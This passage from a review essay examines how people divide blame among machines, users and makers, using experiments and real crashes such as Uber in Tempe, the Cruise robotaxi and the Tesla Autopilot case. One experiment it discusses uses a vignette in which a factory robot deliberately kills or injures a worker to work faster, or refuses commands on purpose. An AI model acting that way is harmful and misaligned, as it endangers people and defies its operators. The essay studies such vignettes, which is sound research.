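Whether Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame, for the robot as well as for the human and the company. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, start from the finding that people judge machines mostly by consequences and humans mostly by intentions. But in the potato story, at least, blame of the robot depended more on what it knew than on the effects of its fertiliser.

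Stuart and Kneer tested what they call the slippery slope hypothesis, which holds that people correctly see that a machine is directed at a goal, take the intentional stance towards it, slide into crediting it with real mental states, and end up blaming it. If the mental words were only a convenient way of speaking, people should choose a more cautious phrase when offered one. Stuart and Kneer therefore asked participants to rate four statements, which said that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information or was aware that the groundwater would be polluted. Participants did not favour the cautious wordings any more for the robot than for the human. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it when they say that a robot knows something.

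That conclusion seems too strong. Half of the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this," so their agreement that he knew it came partly from the story itself. Participants also rated each phrase separately instead of choosing between them. In the experiment by Fiala and colleagues, where people had to choose, they preferred "identified" to "knew".

The experiment also can't show that seeing a goal starts the slide, because Jarvis uses the fertiliser for the same goal, growing more potatoes, in all twelve versions of the story. Participants also rated how much Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater. Their ratings were higher when Jarvis knew about the pollution, but the average stayed below the middle of the scale for the human, the company and the robot. People apparently distinguished between wanting potatoes and wanting pollution. Each participant judged only the Jarvis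 in their own story, so nobody who read about the robot rated the company that owned it.

To the researchers' surprise, people blamed the robot *less* when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain washed the fertiliser away. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when somebody has been hurt, people want a human to answer for it, so they stop treating the robot as a culprit. The evidence for this effect is thin. The difference was just significant in the scenario where the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant where it didn't (p = .078). *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* repeated the contrast between illness and no illness and found no significant difference in blame for the robot (p = .42).

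*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) examined whom people see as in the wrong after real events, such as a beauty contest in which the AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. The researchers varied whether the story included the violation and whether it explained the AI's algorithm. Including the violation made people see the AI as more in the wrong, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that anything immoral had happened.

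This result may not show the scapegoating that critics fear, even though the AI's makers were judged no worse than if the contest had been fair. An act can be wrong without the one who did it being to blame, as when a baby breaks a vase. Kneer and Stuart's participants judged the use of the fertiliser about equally wrong for all three robots but blamed the simplest one much less.

Shank and DeSanti also found that people who read about the algorithm saw slightly more mind in the AI, although the difference was marginal. The explanation may have made the program sound cleverer, though one might expect a description of the mechanism to have the opposite effect. Like Joo's first study, theirs measured perceived mind but did not vary it directly, so the link they report between perceived mind and wrongness could run in either direction.

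### Harm on purpose and harm by malfunction

The researchers in all these experiments changed what a machine was like or what it knew. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to changing what the machine wanted. Their stories are about George, a robot that welds plates onto truck bumpers, and Lucy, who maintains the factory's machines. In one version, George learns that it can work faster without Lucy's interference and intentionally crushes her head. In another, George malfunctions, fails to recognise her and kills her by accident. George has the same human name and the same ability to recognise faces and voices in both versions, so they don't differ in how human-like it is.

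The first experiment had 276 participants, some of whom read a third version that didn't say whether the death was intentional. In the second experiment, with 186 participants, George only cuts Lucy's finger. In the third experiment, with 151 participants, George either refuses her commands on purpose or fails to take them because of a fault, and the company loses a fifth of its profit for the quarter. Participants rated how much the robot, the company and the developers each deserved blame, condemnation and punishment, on a scale from one to seven. The table gives the averages.

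| Harm | Cause | Robot | Company | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | On purpose | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Death | Malfunction | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Cut finger | On purpose | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Cut finger | Malfunction | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Lost business | On purpose | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Lost business | Malfunction | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

In all six stories, people blamed the developers most and the robot least. They blamed the robot more if it had acted on purpose, but they didn't blame the company or the developers any less. After the death, they blamed the company and the developers about the same amount in both versions. After the cut finger and the lost business, they blamed both significantly more if the robot had acted on purpose.

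These figures also show how forced shares could mislead. If the ratings for the cut finger are turned into percentages, the company's share falls from 39% after a malfunction to 33% after a deliberate cut, and the developers' share falls from 43% to 37%. A researcher who had only the shares might report that people blamed the humans less when George acted intentionally, when they had blamed them more.

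It makes sense that a robot's bad intentions should count against its developers. A machine that learns to get rid of the person in its way has presumably been rewarded for speed, and somebody chose that reward without ruling out violence. A worn-out part is easier to excuse. This effect didn't appear after the death, perhaps because ratings for the developers were already near the top of the scale or, as Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suggest, because the death was so serious that people blamed the humans whether or not the robot meant it. In the second experiment, people also rated the deliberate cut as a slightly worse injury. The story said Lucy needed stitches and a few days off after the deliberate cut, but was back the next day after the accidental one. This difference in the injuries might account for some of the extra blame.

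Participants credited George with more feeling and more agency if it had hurt Lucy on purpose. In a statistical analysis, the increase in perceived feeling helped account for the extra blame for the robot, but the increase in perceived agency did not. Dawtry and Callan found the reverse, possibly because the two teams measured agency differently. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba asked whether George could remember, recognise people, reason and communicate, and participants already knew from the story that George recognises faces and takes commands. Dawtry and Callan's questions included self-control, which has more to do with whether someone could have acted otherwise.

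In the first experiment, the deliberate version also ended by saying that it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which invites readers to think that it might. That sentence can't fully explain why George seemed to have more feeling after a deliberate cut, because the effect remained when the second experiment left it out. In the third experiment, people didn't attribute significantly more mind to George when it refused commands on purpose, yet they still blamed it more. Malle and colleagues' theory can explain this, because it makes blame depend on whether an act was intentional, not on how rich the agent's mental life is.

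These results are the most relevant so far to worries about goal ascription, but the deliberate version of the story combines two ideas, that George wants to work faster and that George means to hurt Lucy. People who say that a satnav wants them to turn left, or that a video site is trying to keep them watching, are ascribing only a goal, without any intent to harm. A fairer test would add a story in which George is trying to work faster, nothing malfunctions, and it swings its arm without checking whether anyone is there. If the theory is right, readers will ask who should have made George check, and most will probably name the developers.

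## Experiments on dividing blame among user, machine and maker

A driver who follows her satnav down the wrong road can blame the device, its maker, or herself for not reading the signs. In the experiments in the previous section, participants read about accidents in which they had no part, and they seldom rated how much the user was to blame. Other researchers have asked participants to rate the user as well. People's answers may then depend on whether they are judging themselves and on how much the user could have done to prevent the harm.

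### Getting there and getting lost

*The attribution of success when using navigation aids* (2014) reports a survey of 113 people about finding their way on foot. Each read three short stories about somebody else's journey, one with a paper map, one with a route-planning website and one with a satnav. They rated how much the result was due to the traveller's skill and, on a separate scale, how much it was due to the aid. They also described a memorable journey of their own and what had made it go well or badly, and the researchers sorted these answers into categories.

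People tended to credit their own skill when they arrived without trouble and to blame the aid when they were delayed, a pattern psychologists call self-serving bias. They did the reverse when judging others, crediting the aid for other people's successes and blaming their failures on poor skill.

The comparison between self and others is not quite fair, because the participants' own journeys were real and the other people's were invented. Someone who got lost last month may know that the map was out of date, whereas a reader of a three-line story can only guess. Participants also chose which of their own journeys to describe, and answered in their own words instead of on a scale.

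In both parts of the survey, people also gave more weight to skill when the traveller had a paper map and more to the aid when she had a satnav, with the website in between. That seems reasonable, since a satnav does the planning that a map leaves to its reader. The aids differed in how much of the work they did, and nothing in the survey concerned what they were trying to do. It also had no questions about the company behind the aid, so it can't show whether people who blame a satnav excuse its maker.

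Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, tested self-serving bias by sending 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then gave each student a randomly assigned performance report, regardless of the student's real time. Half the reports ranked the student first out of 74 players and half ranked the student 68th. The students then rated whether "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they had felt in control of the game.

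Losing had no statistically significant effect on either answer (p = .15 for the app and .06 for control). If anything, the less sociable students thought the app had acted *less* deliberately when they lost, the opposite of what we would expect if they were looking for something to blame. The question about acting deliberately is unusually close to goal ascription, but the experiment had so few students that it could have missed a large effect, and an app can act deliberately without deserving blame.

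### Judging oneself and judging Alex

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, made the comparison between self and others fairer by changing only who owned the car in the story. In their first study, 391 Americans imagined that they, or someone called Alex, owned a Tesla. The owner chose an "Assertive" driving profile, and the car kept its speed across a junction and hit a pedestrian. Participants rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, on scales from −50 to 50. Their ratings averaged −33 for themselves and −36 for Alex.

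People also rated the car's abilities slightly higher when it was their own (3.9 out of seven, against 3.5 for Alex's car). The researchers adapted the four questions from the experiment with Iris and used the answers as a stand-in for how much responsibility people gave the car. But an owner can rate her car's sensors highly without blaming it. The paper's full title states that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for others', yet none of its three studies asked how responsible the AI was.

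The second study gives better evidence that an AI's advice can serve as an excuse. Its 587 participants imagined that they or another person had ten dollars to split with a stranger and consulted an AI adviser called Delphi. About half read a story that ended with an even split. The others read two versions in which they or the other person kept eight dollars, after Delphi had labeled this split ethical in one version and unethical in the other. The table gives the participants' average ratings.

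| Who kept eight dollars | Delphi had approved | Delphi had disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | −12 | −18 |
| Somebody else | −21 | −13 |

People judged themselves more leniently than others when the AI had approved, and more harshly when it had disapproved. In a third study, they judged a person of their own gender more leniently than one of the other gender if Delphi had approved the selfish split, but not if the story left Delphi out.

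People seem readier to accept "the AI said it was fine" from themselves than from a stranger. A human adviser might have provided just as good an excuse, and Dong and Bocian recommend adding one to future experiments. The differences may also be less certain than they look, because the paper's reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four people.

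In all three studies the researchers varied who had done wrong, and in the last two they also varied whether an AI had supplied an excuse. They never varied the AI's goal. A person could use the excuse without thinking that Delphi wanted anything, much as she might cite a rule book.

### A warning from an AI or from a plain device

Self-interest can't explain any shift of blame to a machine when people are judging a stranger. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver at a junction in bad visibility, with another car approaching that has priority. The driver's AI assistant is either active or inactive, and communicates either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. He crashes in some versions and not in others. The 746 participants rated from −100 to 100 how far they agreed that the driver was responsible, and separately that the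 assistant was.

People rated the assistant 47 points more responsible for a crash if it had been active, and the driver 28 points less responsible. Making the warning more human-like, with speech instead of a vibrating steering wheel, did not change the ratings. People described the assistant as a tool whether or not it had been active.

A follow-up study with 194 people used the same crash but replaced the AI with a non-AI device. In the main analysis, neither rating differed significantly between the active and inactive device. Longin and colleagues conclude that people divide responsibility between a driver and an AI, but not between a driver and a plain instrument, although they see both the AI and the instrument as tools.

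The experiments give better evidence about the machine's responsibility than about the driver's. Being active greatly raised the AI's responsibility rating but did not raise that of a simple warning device. The driver's rating apparently dropped in both cases, by 28 points with the AI (95% confidence interval 17 to 38) and by 17 with the warning device (6 to 29). These ranges overlap so much that the experiments don't establish that an AI reduces a driver's responsibility any more than a warning device does.

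The AI got far more credit than blame. People rated the active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when he crashed. This matches the navigation survey, where people judging somebody else's journey also credited the aid with success. Longin and colleagues treat this as a bias. A simpler explanation may be that a warning helps prevent a crash when the driver acts on it, but hardly causes one when it fails.

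### When driver and car both make a mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues used stories about cars that a human and a machine can both steer. One is the main driver, and the other is a standby driver who corrects mistakes. In every story the car kills a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing.

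Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame and how much each had caused the death. Because the two sets of ratings were very similar, the researchers combined them, so the results don't distinguish blame from causation.

After a bad intervention, people blamed whichever party had made the mistake, and they blamed humans and machines about equally. In the first study, a machine that swerved wrongly scored 84 for blame and a human who did so scored 87, while their blameless partners scored under 20. People did distinguish between human and machine after a missed intervention, when both had made mistakes. The table gives the averages for the 786 people in the first study.

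| Main driver | Standing by | Main driver's rating | Rating of the one standing by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed a machine less when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine, though it had done exactly the same thing. Awad and colleagues describe this as blame shifting away from the machine and towards the human. The ratings support only the first half of that description. A human who shared the car with a machine scored 73 or 78, about the same as one who shared it with another human. (On a forced-share measure the human's part would have risen anyway, because the machine's rating fell.)

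A second study, with 779 people, found the same drop when it compared cars in which a human and the machine shared the driving with a fully self-driving car. The machine or its manufacturer scored 76 for blame when the machine drove alone, 60 when a human was standing by, and 49 when the human was the main driver. A passenger who had no part in the driving still scored 33.

The reason for the drop is still unclear. People rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable doesn't explain it. The human's role as supervisor doesn't fully explain it either, because the machine also got less blame when it was the one supervising. The drop disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one person or five and neither choice was obviously right.

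Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. In three studies with 628 people, on driving, medicine and military decisions, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, blame for one party reduced blame for the other. This also held for both humans and machines, so a person may be blamed less when another party makes a mistake, whether that party is a human or a machine.

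### A driver who had no time to take over

If blame depends on what someone could have done, people should blame a driver less when the car hands back control too late. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this with 250 people, 12 of whom they later excluded. Everyone read about Robyn, whose partly automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encounters a situation it can't handle and signals her to take over immediately. She doesn't take over, and the car crashes.

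The researchers varied Robyn's state of mind. In one story she was watching the road, and in the others she was looking for a podcast, reading the news on the car's screen, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware she was, whether she could have taken control successfully, and how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer each were.

Participants mostly held Robyn, the driver, responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, the car scored about 65 points lower than she did on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to take over, but blamed her about ten points more than an attentive one. The study estimated that a driver judged 20 points less able to avoid the crash would get only one or two points less blame. Blame did not shift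 to the car or its maker either.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because anybody's attention drifts when they supervise a machine for long periods. The driver becomes what researchers call a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over. The participants might answer that she knew the risk when she set out, as Lauwaert and Oimann did about the driver with epilepsy. In many of the written comments, they do make a similar point, arguing that Robyn chose to use the car and that the manual told her to keep watching.

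That answer works well for a driver who decides to read the news, but less well for one whose mind wanders, since nobody decides to daydream. Yet participants blamed the two about equally, perhaps because they thought anyone can pay attention by trying. The stories didn't mention the research on how hard that is, and 201 of the 250 participants had rarely or never driven such a car. No one has yet tested whether they would blame Robyn less if they knew more about supervising one.

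The comments also suggest that drawing attention to faults in the manufacturer's conduct or the car's design might shift blame to the manufacturer. People who pointed out such faults held the manufacturer more responsible and the driver less. Those who wrote that the car could not be to blame because it was only a machine held both the driver and the manufacturer less responsible. These groups were small and people chose their own arguments, but the results give another reason to doubt that describing a car as a mere machine shifts blame to its manufacturer.

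In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) compared drivers of ordinary cars with users of self-driving ones, and soldiers who caused harm directly with soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot. People put more blame on the drivers of ordinary cars and the soldiers who acted themselves. Other parties received more blame when the human was less involved in the harm or knew less about the programming that led to it. An earlier experiment by McManus and Rutchick found that the features of a self-driving car affected how responsible people thought its owner was for a fatal crash.

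*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a similar pattern for autonomy. People judged the supervisor of a completely autonomous AI or robot less responsible, and less deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of one that worked under supervision. But they held other potentially liable people and organisations more responsible when the machine was autonomous.

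### A therapist, its developer and a clinician

In an experiment on mental health care, a machine's involvement disadvantaged developers most. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after asking for help. Half read that she had used BeBetter, an AI therapist, and half that she had spoken to Ben, who worked on a helpline. BeBetter or Ben was caring, scripted or uncaring. Participants rated the therapist, the clinician who had recommended the service, and Alex, who had either developed the AI or trained the helpline's staff.

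When Ben was uncaring, people blamed him far more than his superiors, Alex and the clinician. When BeBetter was uncaring, they blamed all three parties to a similar degree. The AI got about as much blame as Ben did, so the difference was mainly that Alex and the clinician got more blame when the AI was uncaring than when Ben was. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives".

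The ratings of foresight help to explain this. People thought that an uncaring Ben could foresee the harm better than Alex, but that Alex could foresee it better than an uncaring BeBetter. A trainer can also expect a helpline worker to use his own judgment, while a developer decides how a program will respond. But people blamed BeBetter as much as Ben despite thinking it less able to foresee the harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blame depends on foresight. With about 50 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the three parties.

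Qiao and colleagues chose not to ask whether the patient was responsible, because of the subject matter, but some participants raised it themselves. About a quarter of the comments mentioned the patient's own decision when the therapist had been caring, compared with 4% when it had been uncaring. The experiment therefore covers the developer, the machine and a clinician, but not the user, on whom the driving studies focus.

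### Explaining why the app got it wrong

A user who can see how a machine reached its answer is more likely to notice a mistake, and so might find it harder to blame the machine for misleading her. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, tested this with Forestly, an app that identifies mushrooms. In the first study, 410 people used it to decide which of 15 photographed mushrooms they would pick. Half saw only the app's verdict. The other half also saw which parts of the photograph had most affected the verdict, along with similar pictures from the app's training data.

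Both groups then imagined that they had trusted the app about a mushroom and given the mushroom to a friend, who was poisoned. On a seven-point scale, people who had seen explanations blamed the AI slightly less (3.7 against 4.2). They didn't blame themselves significantly more (5.5 against 5.3). If the explanations made people feel that they should have caught the mistake, their ratings of their own blame barely reflected it.

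The effect on blame for the AI did not appear in a second study, in which 501 people saw either no explanations or one of three kinds, including the two from the first study, each shown on its own. Average blame for the AI was 4.7 without explanations and between 4.5 and 4.6 with them, and none of the differences was significant. The two kinds of explanation may work only in combination, or the first result may have been a fluke.

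The researchers tested only mechanistic explanations. A goal-based explanation, such as that the app avoids calling a safe mushroom poisonous, might affect blame quite differently, because a reader would ask who chose that priority and whether it suits people about to eat a mushroom.

The second study asked about four parties. People blamed themselves (4.7) and the AI (4.6) about equally, the developers somewhat less (4.3) and the poisoned friend least (3.7). Blame for the AI was unrelated to self-blame, with a correlation of 0.01. This suggests that people were not using the AI as a scapegoat, since those who blamed it more should then have blamed themselves less. Blame for the AI and blame for its developers rose together, with a correlation of 0.63. Many people evidently grouped the app with its makers when assigning blame.

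### What is left for goals to explain

None of these researchers varied whether participants were told a machine's goal, and most of their findings seem explainable without one. People wanted to know who had made a mistake and who could have prevented it, and they sometimes blamed themselves less than others. Malle and colleagues' theory predicts much of this for unintended harm, although Robyn's case shows that people can recognize that someone was less able to prevent a crash and still blame her just as much.

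Two results are harder to explain. People blame a machine less when it shares a car with a human than when its partner is another machine. The machine's goal probably doesn't explain this, since it had the same job and failed at it in the same way in both cases. People also assign responsibility to an AI assistant but not to a plain device. Longin and colleagues suggest that people credit the AI with some form of intentionality. People might suppose that an AI is trying to keep the driver safe, while a simple sensor only reacts. But they might also suppose that an AI can detect more in bad visibility, and so could have done more to help. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the label "AI" suggests both.

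Mentioning a machine's goal might also affect blame by drawing attention to whoever chose it. In Dong and Bocian's story, the owner picked the "Assertive" profile. If she says afterwards that the car was trying to get across the junction quickly, that is a poor excuse, because she set that preference. The same explanation would count against the manufacturer if the car had no other profile. To test this, a researcher could keep the crash and the driver's chance to intervene the same, and vary only whether the driver or the manufacturer had set the car's priorities. Participants would rate the blame due to the driver, the car and the manufacturer separately.

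The most direct evidence so far comes from the mushroom study, in which Leichtmann and colleagues asked people whom they blamed and whether the AI had acted with intention. People who saw more intention in the AI did not blame it significantly more (a correlation of 0.09), and they blamed themselves neither more nor less (0.00). They blamed its developers slightly more (0.19), although one would expect them to blame developers less if seeing intention in a machine shielded its makers from blame. These are only correlations, and most participants saw no intention at all, with an average answer of 1.8 on a scale from one to five.

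## Who was held responsible after real accidents

Participants in those experiments read only a short story, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. After a real accident, investigators can recover the machine's records, and somebody may go to prison or pay millions. Real cases can therefore help test whether saying that a machine decided something protects the people who made it. The test is rough because a court can penalise only a person or an organisation. None of the software in the cases below was a defendant, so blaming the machine could help its maker in court only by reducing what the maker owed.

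### The moral crumple zone

Robyn, the driver blamed for not taking over from her car in time, is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary of Elish's idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, blaming the nearest operator protects the technological system at that person's expense, and this can happen by accident or on purpose.

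One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They concluded that there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. The fault was the same kind as the stuck valve in McCarthy's house, where no device registered that its command had failed. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although they had acted sensibly on what the panel showed.

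In Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an early article on the idea, Elish gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. In 2009 the plane flew into a storm on its way from Brazil to France, and ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings and little recent practice at that altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that blaming pilot error leaves out the designers, who had automated the routine flying and left people to handle the emergencies.

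### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software assigned goals to objects to predict where they would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An unidentified object got no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crossing got no explicit goal either, although the software could project a path from their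 speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous locations.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
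| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The software was inferring goals from behaviour, as a driver does when she wonders why her satnav picked a lane. It failed because walking across the road was not one of the goals it could infer.

When the software predicted a collision, it did nothing for a second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. Uber had also turned off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the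 car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The journalist Andrew J. Hawkins, reporting on the board's preliminary findings, wrote that the vehicle "decided it needed to brake" 1.3 seconds before the impact. This wording makes the car sound like an agent, but it hardly excuses Uber. Hawkins added in the same sentence that the company had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, and a reader who believes the car decided to brake may be angrier with the people who kept it from braking.

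Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it, and in roughly the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Federal rules say the board's investigations are not meant to determine anyone's liability, so these findings don't rank blame. The rules also bar anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

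Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which, according to ABC15, carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber, and the company had settled with members of Herzberg's family.

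An MIT Technology Review article on Elish's work compares Vasquez's position with that of the Air France pilots. The comparison fits the outcome, because only the person in the driving seat got a criminal record, although the company's decisions had contributed to the crash. It fits less well on control, because the pilots were struggling with confusing instruments, whereas Vasquez could have braked at any moment and wasn't looking. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

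But the board also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had sent test cars along that route about 50,000 times and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. One can think Vasquez deserved her conviction and also think Uber was treated too leniently.

### A robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi with nobody inside, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. She was crossing against the signal when a person driving a Nissan hit her, knocked her into the robotaxi's path and fled. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

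Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what the software had registered. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for a possible collision between them. It then lost continuous track of her after the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi braked in response to something unidentified in its lane.

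The software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to respond by leaving traffic and stopping somewhere safer, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before the remote assistance staff in Arizona could intervene. It stopped for good only because it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

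An onlooker might well have said that the robotaxi was trying to make things safer. That would have fairly described the manoeuvre's purpose, but it would have led her to expect the car to stay where it was. Like the invented car that lost its record of the girl behind the van, the robotaxi had no record of the person at risk.

In its later public statement, Cruise described the car as "determining the collision to be a side impact" and then pulling forward. The company also wrote that the car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. But according to Koopman, Cruise's own technical investigators had calculated that the car would have missed her completely if it had begun to brake as soon as she entered its lane.

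The company got into more trouble for what its staff told people afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. According to Luu's summary of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report to Cruise, the department maintains that the video Cruise played for it ended before the car dragged the woman. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise and General Motors are both clients of the firm, and that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

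Cruise's chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to Michigan Public (2024), and the company later cut 24% of its workforce. The website Humanoid Liability lists a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to the federal road safety regulator, a $1.5 million civil penalty and a settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman. The robotaxi had a name, Panini, but it could not be held responsible for the misleading briefing.

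### A driver and his copilot

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed that "if the car saw something in front of it", it would warn him and brake, according to The Independent's *Two Tesla court cases raise the question*. An expert witness said that McGee thought of the car as his copilot, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. These are beliefs about what the car could detect and what job it was doing, and none of them requires the car to want anything.

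They may still have affected how he supervised it. A lawyer asked whether he would have taken his eyes off the road to reach for the phone in any car other than a Tesla on Autopilot, and he answered, "I don't believe so." He said this six years after the crash, when he had an obvious reason to see it that way. According to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), he said of the car, "I do feel like it failed me," but also accepted that watching the road and braking were his responsibility alone. A researcher using separate ratings for the driver and the car could have recorded high blame for both.

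Tesla argued that the fault was entirely McGee's. After the verdict, it complained that the plaintiffs had invented a story "blaming the car", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Manufacturers have good reason to resist that story. Product liability law holds them responsible for defects in their cars, so saying "the car did it" is closer to accusing Tesla than to excusing it.

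In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The jury had to divide responsibility among a list of parties that did not include the car. The resulting percentages are also a poor guide to who was punished most, because the punitive damages against Tesla were almost five times its part of the compensation. The effect of the percentages also depends on the legal rules. If McGee had been the injured person suing Tesla, the same 67% share would have left him with nothing in most American states.

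The plaintiffs' lawyers focused their criticism on Tesla's decisions to call the system Autopilot, to let it run on roads it wasn't designed for, and to check only weakly whether drivers were paying attention. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups reply that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there and be hit by the car behind.

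Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending as of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's last update in July (2026). Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments, which Electrek says overlap with a failed state bill to limit manufacturers' liability.

Other juries have sided with Tesla. In 2023, a California jury decided that Autopilot was not responsible for a driver's death. Fortune (2023) called the case the first Autopilot lawsuit over a death to reach trial. By the time of the Florida trial, Tesla had won two jury cases and settled at least four over deadly accidents.

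### Blaming a chatbot or an algorithm

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is known for the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This contradicted the airline's policy, which was on another page of the site. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

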